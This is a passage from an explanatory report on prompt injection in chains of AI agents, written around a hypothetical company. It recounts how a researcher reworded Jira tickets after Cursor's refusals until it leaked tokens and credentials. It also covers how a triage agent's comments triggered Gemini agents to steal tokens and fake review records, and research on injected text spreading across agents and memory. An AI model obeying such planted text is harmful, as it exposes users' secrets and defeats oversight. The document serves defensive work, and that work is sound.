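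Agents in a chain may also take Slack messages as input. Heino Gevers of Mimecast, which sells security for email and collaboration tools, describes this route in IT-Online's *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (2026). An employee pastes a password into a shared workspace, and another department's AI assistant, connected to the same Slack channel or Jira project, indexes it. Gevers's example is an accident with no attacker, but an assistant that picks up a password this way would also pick up a planted message. If Tarnfield's feedback analysis agent read the sales team's Slack channel, text planted in a lead form could have reached the coding agent through SalesBleed, even with the numeric table in place.

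### From a support email to a coding agent

Zenity had shown a product-side attack a year earlier as part of AgentFlayer, a series it presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the series also covered ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Einstein.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a developer who has connected Cursor to Jira through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to outside tools and data. The developer can then ask Cursor to read a ticket and deal with it. If the company also copies requests into Jira from Zendesk, a customer support system, anyone who can email the support address can write text that Cursor will read.

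Zenity's published tests start with the ticket already in Jira. The email part of the route is based on how companies commonly set up these systems, and a company can easily check whether its own setup works this way.

The researcher first tried to steal secret keys stored in the code repository by openly asking for them in a ticket. Cursor refused, writing in its displayed reasoning that it should not search for or expose sensitive data. The researcher then reworded the ticket so that it no longer named the keys, and Cursor found a login token in the repository and sent it out.

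Cursor could leak the token to an attacker by making a web request with the token in the address, or by adding the token to the Jira ticket as a comment. Some companies synchronise Jira and Zendesk in both directions, so the comment could reach the support conversation, where the person who sent the original email can read it.

The other test targeted dummy Amazon Web Services credentials that the researcher had planted in the developer's own files, outside the project. Cursor refused several attempts, citing security concerns. The version that worked was encoded and written as a troubleshooting request, and it described the file and its contents indirectly. Cursor searched the local folders, found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them. Cursor's External-File Protection setting was on, but it didn't prevent the agent from reading files outside the project.

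Cursor's approval setting determined how far each test went. Cursor can ask the developer before each tool call or, in auto-run mode, act without asking. Zenity says developers often choose auto-run because approving every call is exhausting. With auto-run on, Cursor sent out the repository token without anyone's approval. For the Amazon credentials, the researcher switched auto-run off as a precaution, so the final request waited for approval. Zenity says Cursor would otherwise have sent the credentials automatically, which is very plausible but was not tested.

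The refusals show that the model's training provided some protection, but that this protection depended heavily on wording. Zenity's researcher could read why Cursor refused and adjust the next ticket. A stranger who emails a support address gets no such explanation, but anyone can get a copy of Cursor, test tickets on it privately and send only the version that works. The target company would then see one ticket, without any earlier failed attempts that could have warned it.

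Zenity reported the issue to Cursor's developers on 27 June, and they replied three days later that it was a known issue. They advised users to review each MCP connection before installing it, to connect only to trusted content, and to list sensitive files in a settings file that keeps them away from the agent. Zenity also recommends the settings file, but only as a best-effort measure. Zenity's post does not mention any change to the product or any real attack.

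### One agent triggers another in Google's repository

In the Salesforce and Cursor cases, a stranger's text reached a single agent with too much authority. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, examined a system whose designers let the public reach only a weak agent and let only trusted people start the powerful ones.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes the system, which ran in the GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a Python toolkit for building agents. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) there. A triage agent read incoming pull requests and had three tools, for viewing, labeling and commenting on them. Other agents, based on Google's Gemini models, could carry out instructions or review code, but they started only when someone with a trusted role in the repository wrote a comment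 that began with a particular mention.

The weakness was the account the triage agent used to post comments, adk-bot. It was an ordinary GitHub user account with collaborator status rather than a registered bot with limited rights, so the rule guarding the Gemini agents treated its comments as coming from a trusted collaborator. A stranger who could influence what the triage agent wrote could therefore start a Gemini agent without having the right to do so.

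Lisichkin tested this in a separate project that copied Google's setup. At first the triage agent ignored the planted text because its instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then wrote a pull request that followed the guidelines and presented the comment as a routine part of triage. The triage agent posted the comment, and the Gemini agent started and followed the instructions in it. The Gemini agent's settings placed no limit on its built-in tools, so it could run any command on its host machine. An attacker could use that access to take the agent's GitHub access token.

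That token could edit issues and other people's comments, submit and dismiss reviews, and change labels, but it could not change the code. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might use these rights. The attacker submits a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code, waits for a human to take a first look, and then submits a second pull request containing the planted text. With the stolen rights, the attacker rewrites the human's comment so that it seems to approve the change and request an automated review. The attacker then posts an approving review under the name of GitHub's automation account, cancels the real review request and adds an "approved" label. A maintainer who opens the malicious pull request sees a complete but fake review record.

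A maintainer would still have had to merge the change. Google's reward panel declined to pay for the report, saying that the repository doesn't merge pull requests automatically after a bot's review and that the panel doesn't reward reports that depend on deceiving a person. Google still credited Pillar and hardened the repository.

Google is right that the attack did not change the code. But a reviewer has to rely on the evidence in front of them, and here the attacker could have written most of it. Tarnfield's agents also pass along claims like the approval in the record, and a busy person may accept that approval for the same reason an agent does.

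Over the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two more workflows to the same repository. One analysed an issue whenever an outsider opened or updated it. The other wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request, but only after a trusted person had commented with a specific command. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, so planted text in an issue could make the agent post that command itself.

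More was at risk in this pair because the machine running the fixing agent held adk-bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud account. The agent's only safeguard was a check that limited its commands to Git and the GitHub command-line tool. An attacker could get around that limit because Git can start other programs and nothing checked the files the agent wrote. Pillar's video shows a planted issue leading to the theft of the adk-bot token.

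It is unclear how much damage the token could have done. Lisichkin says public information doesn't show whether it could change the main code directly. Google told Pillar that code also goes through an internal import and review before it reaches its codebase, which reduced the impact. Google confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, but within a project used only for managing GitHub.

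By 2 July Google had removed the issue-analysing and issue-fixing workflows from the repository, although the adk-bot token still had broad permissions. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. Lisichkin says human review and protections on the main code kept the repository from being compromised.

### Is an attack between agents anything new?

Pillar calls its finding the first practical, real-world case of one agent being used to exploit another in a production system. That claim needs some qualification because Lisichkin ran the Gemini chain in a copy, although Google's configuration was real and in use. Nine months earlier, Costello had also shown one ServiceNow agent enlisting another, in a configuration of his own.

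This case combines ordinary prompt injection with an ordinary permissions mistake. The triage agent followed a stranger's text, and administrators were mistakenly giving bots human-style accounts long before language models existed. The case can be explained without a new theory of how models fail.

The objection matters less for someone assessing a chain, because the usual review would have passed each part. The triage agent could only label and comment, so a reviewer would rate it low risk even if an attacker controlled it completely. The Gemini agents accepted commands only from trusted accounts, so a reviewer would conclude that strangers couldn't reach them. A reviewer would see the danger only after noticing that the Gemini agents could take the triage agent's comments as commands. On the map, this is an arrow from the triage agent's comments to the Gemini agents' trigger, labelled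 with the account that makes the connection possible.

Tarnfield could make the same mistake with its ticket filing agent. Suppose the coding agent works only on tickets opened by an employee, and the ticket filing agent uses an employee's account because that was quickest to set up. Every ticket it files then passes the check, including one that began as a stranger's complaint. Giving the filing agent its own account would distinguish its tickets from those opened by employees, which is why Lisichkin recommends separate, narrowly limited identities.

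### Who is responsible

Vendors and researchers mostly agree about what happened in these cases but disagree about who was responsible. Cursor's developers said the risk was already known and told users to choose their connections carefully. ServiceNow said its agents had behaved as intended. Google repaired its repository but ruled that an attack that depends on deceiving a maintainer doesn't qualify for a reward. Salesforce went furthest, treating both reports as flaws in its product and changing it each time.

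The vendors' argument has some merit. They can't know which of a customer's data sources contain text from strangers. A company that decided to copy support emails into its Jira knows more about the danger than Cursor's developers, who had no part in that decision. Customers also value convenience, and many would turn confirmation prompts off if the vendor turned them on.

Researchers reply that a known risk is a reason for a safer default. Zenity wants companies to disable auto-run except in environments they have specifically approved. Cursor's advice to connect only to trusted content is also hard to follow. Jira is a respectable product and most of its tickets come from colleagues, so a developer would naturally trust it. If one support email in a thousand tickets breaks the rule, developers can follow it only by not connecting Jira at all, which means giving up the feature they wanted.

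Google's case is the best evidence for the researchers' view that careful configuration is not a realistic solution. Google publishes the toolkit, yet in the toolkit's own repository it gave a public-facing agent a collaborator's account, and within days of the first discovery it added new workflows with the same weakness. A sales operations manager who connects agents at a company like Tarnfield is unlikely to configure them more safely.

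Responsibility is easier to assign for each decision than for each case as a whole. Salesforce is responsible for the expired trusted domain and for the difference between how its filter and a browser read certain addresses, because no customer could have known about either. Cursor is responsible for fixing or renaming its External-File Protection setting, which doesn't stop an agent from reading external files. Customers are responsible for choosing to feed support emails into an engineering tracker and for choosing which account an agent uses. Vendors and customers share responsibility for defaults, but vendors should bear more of it because they set the defaults once for everyone and know that most customers won't change them.

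Inside the customer's company, Gevers holds whoever approved the AI tool accountable. He concedes in IT-Online that this is difficult when that person has left, and that the company then needs to show whether an employee's instruction or the agent itself caused a leak. Planted text makes that harder to show. In SalesBleed, an employee's request started the agent, but the employee had asked it to process a lead and had no part in what it did next. A log that records only the employee, the agent and the action would wrongly implicate the employee.

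### How often attackers do this

None of these demonstrations measures how often such attacks succeed across ordinary companies. The researchers wanted to learn whether an attack was possible, so they chose the configuration, adjusted the text until it worked and published their successes. Zenity mentions one refusal before the repository theft and several before the Amazon credential theft, but doesn't report how often the successful tickets worked when repeated. Cursor has also changed models since mid-2025, so the same tickets might fail today and different ones might succeed.

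Severity scores don't show how often attacks happen. ForcedLeak's 9.4 reflects how much harm the attack could do and how easy it would be to carry out, and it would be the same if no one had ever tried. Opinion surveys don't help much either, because they measure worry. In Mimecast's survey, more than 70% of security and IT decision makers said they expect attacks on platforms like Slack, Teams and Zoom to harm their business in 2026. The companies that publish such figures and demonstrations, including Noma, Zenity, Pillar, AppOmni and Mimecast, all sell protection. This affects which findings they publish and how alarming the headlines are, but it doesn't make their technical findings false, and Salesforce and Google confirmed the essentials by fixing the flaws.

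The lack of known victims is also weak evidence of safety. In the Salesforce attacks, the agent reads records it has permission to read, and a browser or Slack loads a link. Both happen constantly in normal work, so a company could have its list of deals stolen and have no reason to investigate.

Google's repository is the exception because its pull requests and comments are public. Lisichkin found that another researcher had already made the triage agent there repeat a test phrase, and sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts across the repository. So outsiders were trying planted text on a live agent before Pillar published anything. At least one was a researcher, but the post doesn't say how many of the others were hostile.

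Lead forms and support inboxes are private, so only the companies that own them, or the vendors that host them, can do a similar count. Planted text stays in the CRM after an attack, so Tarnfield could search its own leads and tickets for text addressed to an agent and learn how often strangers have tried this kind of attack. The search would miss a hotel chain invented by a rival, because it looks like any other lead.

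## Estimating how far a poisoned output spreads

The map shows everything that planted text could influence, but Tarnfield also needs to estimate how likely the text is to get there. At every handoff between the lead form and the coding agent, the upstream agent has to repeat the text in a form that still works, and the downstream agent has to adopt it. If one agent leaves it out, the attack on that path ends.

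### Multiplying the chances along a path

The simplest estimate gives each handoff a probability and multiplies them. If the text survives each of n handoffs with probability p, it reaches the end of the path with probability pⁿ. For three of Tarnfield's routes, this gives:

| Route | Handoffs | p = 0.95 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead form to outreach | 3 | 86% | 51% | 12.5% |
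| Support ticket to coding | 3 | 86% | 51% | 12.5% |
| Lead form to coding | 7 | 70% | 21% | 0.8% |

At p = 0.5, text in a support ticket is sixteen times as likely to reach the coding agent as text in a lead form, because tickets enter the chain four handoffs later. If Tarnfield is worried about its code and can protect only one of these entry points this month, it should probably start with the tickets.

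An attacker can raise a 0.8% chance of success by submitting the form repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds with probability P, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. With a hundred forms, the 0.8% becomes about 54%. At p = 0.8, ten forms give about a 90% chance.

### Why independence fails

Multiplying is correct if each factor is the chance that the text survives that handoff, given that it survived all the earlier ones. Tarnfield will get a different number if it tests each agent separately and averages over many planted texts. Text that reaches the fifth agent is unusual because it has already got past four others. Agents in one chain often share a model, so whatever worked on the first four will probably work on the fifth.

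Suppose Tarnfield tests its agents with ten planted texts. One survives a handoff 95% of the time and the other nine survive 45% of the time, so the average is 50% and the simple estimate for seven handoffs is 0.8% (0.5^7). But if every agent responds to each text in the same way, the most successful text gets through the whole chain 70% of the time. The average over all ten texts is then 7.3%, about nine times the simple estimate. An attacker who finds out which text is most successful will send only that one and succeed 70% of the time.

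Repeated attempts aren't independent either. Narisetty and colleagues quote a single-attempt success rate of 4.7% for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, presumably because some targets resisted every attack.

The 54% estimate for a hundred lead forms could therefore be too high if the attacker keeps sending text that the chain resists, or far too low if the attacker tests privately on the same model and submits only text that works.

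Using different models for different agents should make them less likely to fail in the same way, but the benefit may be small. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried six attack prompts on 18 models from several companies. One prompt succeeded against all 18 when the attack passed through another agent.

### Commands that arrive from another agent

The same experiment suggests that a poisoned output may pass later handoffs more easily than earlier ones. Lupinacci and colleagues tested each model in an agent that could run commands on a computer, and counted an attack as successful if the agent installed and started malware. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were current in July 2025.

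The researchers delivered the malicious command by three routes. When it came in a user's message, 17 of the 18 models ran it at least once. When the agent found it hidden in a document, 15 did. When one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to another agent with command-line access, all 18 ran it. Llama 4 had refused the command from both the user and the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had refused it from the document.

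These figures count a model as vulnerable if it failed at least once in up to 18 runs (six prompts, each run at most three times). A result of 18 out of 18 therefore means that all 18 models failed at least once, which doesn't justify using a 100% chance of failure per handoff in the path calculation. The agents' instructions contained little security advice because the researchers wanted to measure what the models would do without it.

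Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy and apply weaker checks to them. That may be right, but the tests differed in more than the sender. The second agent received the command without the persuasive text that surrounded it in the document, and its only job was to carry out what the first agent sent. Either difference could explain why a model that had refused before now complied.

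Tarnfield's coding agent is in a similar position whichever explanation is correct. By the time a stranger's request becomes a ticket, other agents have removed any phrasing that might have looked suspicious, and the coding agent's job is to carry out tickets. Testing it only with raw text from the web form could therefore make it look safer than it is.

In every successful attack through a document or another agent, the system still answered the user's original question correctly, so a user would have seen nothing unusual.

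### Text that copies itself, and text that agents repeat anyway

Early research concentrated on planted text with instructions for each agent to copy that text into its output. In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari tested this in *Prompt Infection* on chains in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and others, such as a summarizer and an editor, refined the result. They combined 120 user requests with attacks that aimed to spread scams, malware links or false content, and tested data theft separately. For comparison, they used planted text that could pass an instruction to the next agent but included no instruction to copy it further.

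How far poisoned text spread depended heavily on how much of the message history each agent could see. When agents shared the full history, text that didn't copy itself could still influence later agents, because they could read the original. When each agent saw only part of the history, such text rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying text got further, but its success rate was still about 20% lower than with a shared history, because it stopped spreading when one agent failed to copy it.

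Copying also had a drawback for the attacker. In data theft, which required several agents to do different jobs, text without the copying instructions did better by an average of 8.48% in longer chains with a shared history. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying gave each agent another task it could get wrong. They report full results only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old, so the experiment is more useful for its explanation of how text spreads than for its success rates.

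Later work tracked false claims, which can spread without any instruction to copy them because agents reuse one another's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread with this equation:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, β is the chance that one upstream agent passes it on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The product Π runs over all agents whose output agent i reads.

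The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of those agents succeeds. Suppose Tarnfield's reporting agent receives the same false claim in a score and in a note from outreach, and each alone would lead it to adopt the claim half the time. The probability that it adopts the claim is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The second copy looks like confirmation, although both copies came from the same web form.

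Xie and colleagues estimated β from logs of attacks on common tools for building agent systems. In LangChain, with four agents in sequence, β was 0.985. If Tarnfield's seven handoffs behaved the same way, a claim in the lead form would reach the coding agent about 90% of the time. In a separate five-agent chain, β was 0.92 for a random codeword, which would lower that figure to 56%. The codeword made no claim that agents could believe, so that test measured only whether they repeated a string.

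Simple multiplication can greatly underestimate the spread, as it did for MetaGPT, another tool in the study. MetaGPT's β was 0.593, and multiplying that over the three handoffs between its four agents gives an estimate of 21%. But the false claim reached the final result in 94.4% of the attacks. A likely reason is that MetaGPT's later agents read several earlier documents instead of just the last one, so an agent that ignores a claim in one document sees it again in the next.

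Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign. A claim that few agents hold should start to spread if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table of connections, which measures how strongly the agents feed text back to one another. Tarnfield's original chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0 and the test predicts no growth. But a claim can still travel all the way down the chain, so this result doesn't mean the chain is safe.

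The test is more informative for agents that can recruit one another, as in ServiceNow. If all nine of Tarnfield's agents can exchange messages, the spectral radius is 8. Multiplying it by even a small β of 0.05 gives 0.4, four times a δ of 0.1. Xie and colleagues call the test a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction.

### How a false claim becomes everyone's assumption

Xie and colleagues also tested how often a whole group of agents ends up relying on one false claim. They used six systems, each with three or four agents, and gave the first agent in each system instructions that included an outdated notice about moving a data source. In five systems, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had adopted it. The systems included reviewing agents, but these didn't reliably stop the spread.

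The researchers planted the notice where the agent would expect its developer's instructions. Text from a web form doesn't carry that authority. The result therefore shows what happens after an upstream agent has accepted a claim, but provides little evidence of how often a stranger can get one accepted.

How far the claim spread also depended on where it entered. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent gave work to the others and collected their results. A claim that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If Tarnfield added an orchestrator to direct its nine agents, protecting it would deserve far more effort than protecting any single worker.

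In a separate experiment that more closely resembled an outside attack, Xie and colleagues inserted one false message into the conversation and checked whether it affected the final result. They used data analysis, mathematics and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of system, task and message type.

Plain false claims usually stopped spreading. In LangChain, they affected none of the data analysis or mathematics results and 3.3% of the science results. The main exception was MetaGPT, where they affected 46.7% of the mathematics results. But when the same kind of claim looked like routine policy or a security warning, it succeeded in 76.7–100% of runs in every system except CrewAI, where the range was 31.7–51.7%.

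CrewAI and LangGraph both use a central agent, yet LangGraph's rates for the disguised claims were 98.3–100%. The difference depends on how each system determines what the central agent passes on, which a map of agent connections doesn't show. A security team has to test its own chain to find this out.

The experiments measured the effect of late correction less well. Correcting an error at the second step left an average of 1.0 rounds of polluted work, compared with 3.9 at the sixth. This measure counts the wrong material produced before the correction, so it almost has to rise with delay, and it doesn't show that agents became harder to persuade. Late correction still leaves more to clean up. If Tarnfield discovers a fictitious customer after the requirements agent has written a specification, deleting the lead won't remove the specification.

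### One agent that never changes its view

In some systems, agents discuss a question over several rounds instead of passing an answer along once. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) describes these discussions with a model that the social scientists Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people in a group revise their opinions.

The opinion bᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i gives to some answer in round t. It changes like this:

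bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

The terms are:

- sᵢ is the agent's initial opinion, which comes from its training and instructions. (In the spread equation above, s had a different meaning.)
- γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is its stubbornness, meaning how strongly the initial opinion pulls it back in every round.
- αᵢ, also between 0 and 1, is its resistance to other agents, meaning how far it sticks to its opinion from the previous round.
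- wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. The weights that one agent gives to the others add up to 1.

Suppose Tarnfield's scoring, reporting and feedback analysis agents discuss whether a hotel chain in the CRM really exists. An attacker controls the reporting agent, which gives a probability of 1 in every round. The other two start at 0, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and give equal weight to each of the other agents. Since they have the same settings, they always share the same opinion b:

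b(t+1) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × b(t) + 0.8 × 0.5 × [0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × b(t)] = 0.2 + 0.6b(t)

The two agents' opinion rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and settles at 0.5, the solution to b = 0.2 + 0.6b. They started with no belief in the hotel chain and end up rating it as likely as not, without seeing any evidence.

Without stubbornness (γ = 0), the equation becomes b(t+1) = 0.25 + 0.75b(t), so b reaches 94% after ten rounds and approaches 100%. Abedini and colleagues prove more generally that a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings everyone else in a connected group to that opinion, if all the others have γ = 0 and are at all open to influence. Giving that agent less weight only slows the process.

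With γ back at 0.2, the result also depends on who hears whom:

| Position of the compromised agent | Final opinion of the other two agents |
|---|---|
| In the centre, so the others hear only it | 67% and 67% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 50% and 50% |
| At the edge, heard only by the central agent | 43% (centre) and 29% (edge) |

Adding honest agents helps in the open discussion, where all agents hear one another equally. With nine agents, the eight honest ones settle at 20% instead of 50%. Adding them doesn't help when the compromised agent is in the centre, because each honest agent still hears only the compromised one and still ends at 67%.

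For a one-way chain, the equation reduces to multiplication. With the settings above, each agent has two-thirds of the confidence of the agent before it, so about 6% remains after seven handoffs. This reduction comes entirely from the agents' initial disbelief. Tarnfield's coding agent has no opinion about whether hotels want a payroll export, so its γ for such a claim is probably close to 0, and it would adopt the upstream agent's confidence almost unchanged. Abedini and colleagues suggest raising γ by having agents rely on verified outside databases. At Tarnfield, an agent could look up a hotel chain in a business register before accepting that it exists.

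To see whether language models behave this way, Abedini and colleagues tested six, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of four, six or eight agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. One agent in each group had instructions to defend a wrong answer. The agents reported their probabilities over ten rounds.

When the researchers fitted the equation's settings afterwards to the reported opinions, it explained 85–98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When they fitted it only up to round seven, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds. That is a good fit for such a simple equation, but opinions in these groups usually settled within ten rounds, which should make the last three easier to predict.

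The researchers also told agents how agreeable or persuasive to be. Tarnfield can't apply the γ and α values from these experiments to its own agents, but it can use the equation to compare designs, for example to see why a compromised agent in the centre does more damage than one at the edge.

The equation treats another agent's influence the same whether that agent argues for something or does it. But in an experiment that the security company Check Point reported in October 2026, agents broke rules less often when teammates directly urged them to, while seeing teammates change course raised rule-breaking from 44% to 98%. If this holds more widely, a filter for messages urging an agent to break a rule would miss the stronger influence. At Tarnfield, that influence could come from a ticket history in which other agents appear to have skipped the security review.

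### Planted text that waits in memory

Planted text can also spread after a delay, because an agent may store it and use it in a later task. In one 16-day study of 80 agents, an agent revisited a planted address about 46 hours later. An investigator would find nothing suspicious in the inputs from the day of such a visit, and a test that ended with the first task would have missed the visit.

Stored text can affect an agent only if the agent retrieves it. Lee and Tiwari studied this in a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Before each reply, an agent retrieved three memories based on their relevance, how recently it had used them, and an importance score from 1 to 10 assigned by a language model.

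GPT-4o gave the planted text an average importance of 1.94, so agents retrieved other memories instead and the infection died out after three turns. The researchers then changed the text to influence the scoring model as well, and the text's average score rose to 10. Each retrieval then made the memory look recent again, which helped the agent retrieve it the next time. The infection reached every agent in a town of ten by turn 4.7 on average, and every agent in a town of twenty by turn 6.3.

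The agents in this simulation were easier to control than most because the researchers gave the planted text the same authority as system instructions. The weakness in the memory system doesn't depend on that authority. If a model reads an outsider's text to decide how important it is, the outsider has some influence over how long the text stays in memory.

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to stored notes. If a note has a 2% chance of working each time an agent does a task, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it works at least once in fifty tasks is 64%. If Tarnfield deletes such notes after ten tasks, the probability falls to 18% because each note has fewer chances to work, even though the agents are no better at resisting it.

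### When a chain weakens an attack

Long chains can also destroy planted text. A summary may leave it out, or an agent may copy it too badly for it to work. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o recognised and ignored planted text more often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks better overall because it often failed to copy the text completely or carry out the task. A company that relies on such mistakes may therefore lose some protection when it upgrades to a more capable model.

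A narrow task gives more dependable protection. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their attack with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but replaced the command line with a tool meant only to check whether another computer was reachable. A single agent could pass the malicious command through this tool. With two agents the attack failed because the second needed only the computer's address, so it took that from the message and dropped the rest.

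When the researchers gave the second agent a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the attack worked again with all three models. The extra handoff had helped only while the malicious part of the message seemed irrelevant to the tool, so the second agent wasn't necessarily being cautious. Tarnfield's enrichment agent might similarly discard an instruction in a field where it expects a company's size, but keep it in a field for comments.

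Asking agents to review messages helps only if they catch the problem and their objection stops the message. Xie and colleagues first had each agent check its own output before sending it. Against disguised false claims, this kept the final result clean in at most 19.2% of runs, and in only 0.8% of runs in LangGraph. They then added a checking layer between the agents. This layer split each message into claims and compared them with information it had already confirmed. In its strictest setting, which also looked for outside evidence, it kept 94% of final results clean, averaged over all the attacks.

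When this layer could still check messages but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any defence. So a reviewer at Tarnfield that adds a warning to a ticket but files it anyway may achieve almost nothing. Blocking can also stop legitimate work if the reviewer can't tell good requests from bad ones. Safin and colleagues found that their validator refused more than half of the legitimate tasks.

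On a long path, one strong barrier reduces spread more than a slight improvement at every handoff. If a poisoned output has a 95% chance of surviving each of the seven handoffs from the lead form to coding, it has a 70% chance of reaching the coding agent. Lowering the survival chance to 90% at every handoff reduces that to 48%, while lowering it to 10% at a single handoff reduces it to 7%.

The 7% estimate is reliable only if the barrier works equally well against the texts that get past the other agents. If the barrier is another language model, it may not, because it can share the other agents' weaknesses. Tarnfield's numeric table doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so no instruction can get through that handoff or reach the end of the path, though false numbers still can.

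## Separating agents that read outside text from agents that can act

David C's rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it processes. Tarnfield can follow this rule without severely limiting the coding agent by letting only agents with very few privileges read text from strangers.

The separation has to work even when a model follows instructions planted in the text it reads. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest in which attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

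### Separate accounts and permissions

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job needs. Tarnfield's scoring agent could have an account that writes only the deal value and the priority, so an attacker who controlled the agent could only falsify those two fields. This adds administrative work, since nine agents need nine accounts and every new feature may need a new permission. It usually fails when someone grants a broad permission to fix an urgent problem and never withdraws it.

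Separate accounts also make it possible to tell which agent did what. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, note that agents commonly share one set of database connections, which leaves no proof of which agent wrote a given row. They give each agent its own cryptographic key to sign every change, and the database checks the signature before accepting the change. If an intruder later edits a $149 refund to $10,000 inside the database, the signature no longer matches and the next audit finds the change. But if planted text causes the agent itself to refund $10,000, the agent's signature on that refund is valid.

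Saboo and Dong also run all agent-written code in a sandbox with no network access, 64 megabytes of memory and a five-second limit. Tarnfield's coding agent could test its changes in a similar sandbox, so malicious code couldn't send the company's keys anywhere. Tests that download a package or contact a payroll system would fail there. Developers will want exceptions for those tests, and data could leak through each one.

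### Smaller teams and shorter memories

If all nine of Tarnfield's agents can recruit one another, the map has 72 arrows. Putting the five sales agents, from lead intake to reporting, in one team and the four product agents in another would reduce that to 33: 20 in the sales team, 12 in the product team and one from reporting to feedback analysis. If the arrow between the teams carries only the numeric table, instructions in a lead form can no longer reach the coding agent.

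Text in support tickets can still reach the coding agent, because the feedback-analysis agent is on the same team. Tarnfield should therefore separate these two agents as well, even though they belong to the same department. The drawback is that an agent that gets stuck can't call on a specialist elsewhere until a person adds the connection. The separation fails if someone later deploys a new agent to both teams.

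An agent's memory needs similar limits. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, warn that an agent's history may contain material derived from untrusted data, which should stay out of later calls. Starting the agent with no history each time is safest. An outreach agent can't work that way because it needs a record of what a prospect said last week, but it can keep a separate memory for each prospect.

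*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a small programming language that can copy a conversation with a model, use the copy for one job and then discard it. In one example, a program tells the model once how to extract British postcodes, then processes each of three addresses in a separate copy of the conversation, so nothing in one address can affect the answer for another.

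Tarnfield's reporting agent could read leads the same way, one at a time, and return a feature name from the fixed list for each. If ordinary code then counts the names, a planted lead can raise a count of 4 to 5, but not to 400. This method needs two hundred model calls instead of one, and a model that sees each lead alone can't detect that forty of them look alike.

### Limits on outgoing connections

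Willison (2023) argues in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that an agent that handles both private data and strangers' text should call only services that won't leak the data. It should also produce only links and images that point to approved addresses. SalesBleed showed that a filter can misread an address, so it's safer not to let the agent produce addresses at all.

Enrichment is the difficult case at Tarnfield because it has to visit websites that strangers control, and a web request can carry data in its address. Ordinary code could take the website address from the form and fetch the page before any model sees the CRM record, but the agent then could not follow a promising link.

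Restricting an agent's network access doesn't stop a user from sending out private data by hand. Willison describes an attack in which the assistant's answer persuades the user to copy encoded private data and paste it into the attacker's website.

### A planner, a reader and ordinary code

Willison's main proposal in 2023 was the dual-model pattern. One model, which I'll call the planner, can use tools but never receives outside text. Another, the reader, processes outside text but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the tools and moves values between the models, using names such as VAR1 so the planner can refer to a value without receiving it.

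Suppose a salesperson at Tarnfield asks outreach to send Larkhill Hotels a quote, using the staff numbers and the finance manager's address in Larkhill's latest email.

1. The planner reads the salesperson's request and writes a plan: fetch the email, extract the staff numbers and the address, calculate a price, send the quote.
2. Ordinary code fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. It tells the planner only that VAR1 now exists.
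3. The code gives the email to the reader, which returns a number and an address. The code stores them as VAR2 and VAR3.
4. The code passes VAR2 to the pricing tool and stores the quote as VAR4.
5. The code sends VAR4 to the address in VAR3.

Now suppose the email includes a forwarded message with a planted request for every other hotel's prices. The reader may follow it but has no tool for looking up prices. The planner never receives the request, so the plan has no step for it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planted text can only change the value stored in a variable.

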